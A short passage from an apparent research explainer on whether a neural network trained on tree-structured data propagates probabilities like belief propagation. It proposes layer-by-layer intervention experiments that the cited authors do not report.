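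The fourth row is the most relevant to belief propagation. With the third leaf masked, the parent is a 1 with probability 0.875. A parser that keeps only the most likely symbol would still return 0.70, while a network that passes on that probability would return 0.66. Larger trees would allow many more such comparisons, some with a larger difference between the two predictions.

A negative result at one layer would not be decisive, because the network might store the belief elsewhere or keep several copies. Experimenters would have to repeat the changes across layers and groups of positions. Neither Garnier-Brun and colleagues nor Parley reports such experiments. On a three-layer network trained on the four-level tree, these experiments would also show whether one layer carries out the computation for two levels or the network skips some of the intermediate symbols.
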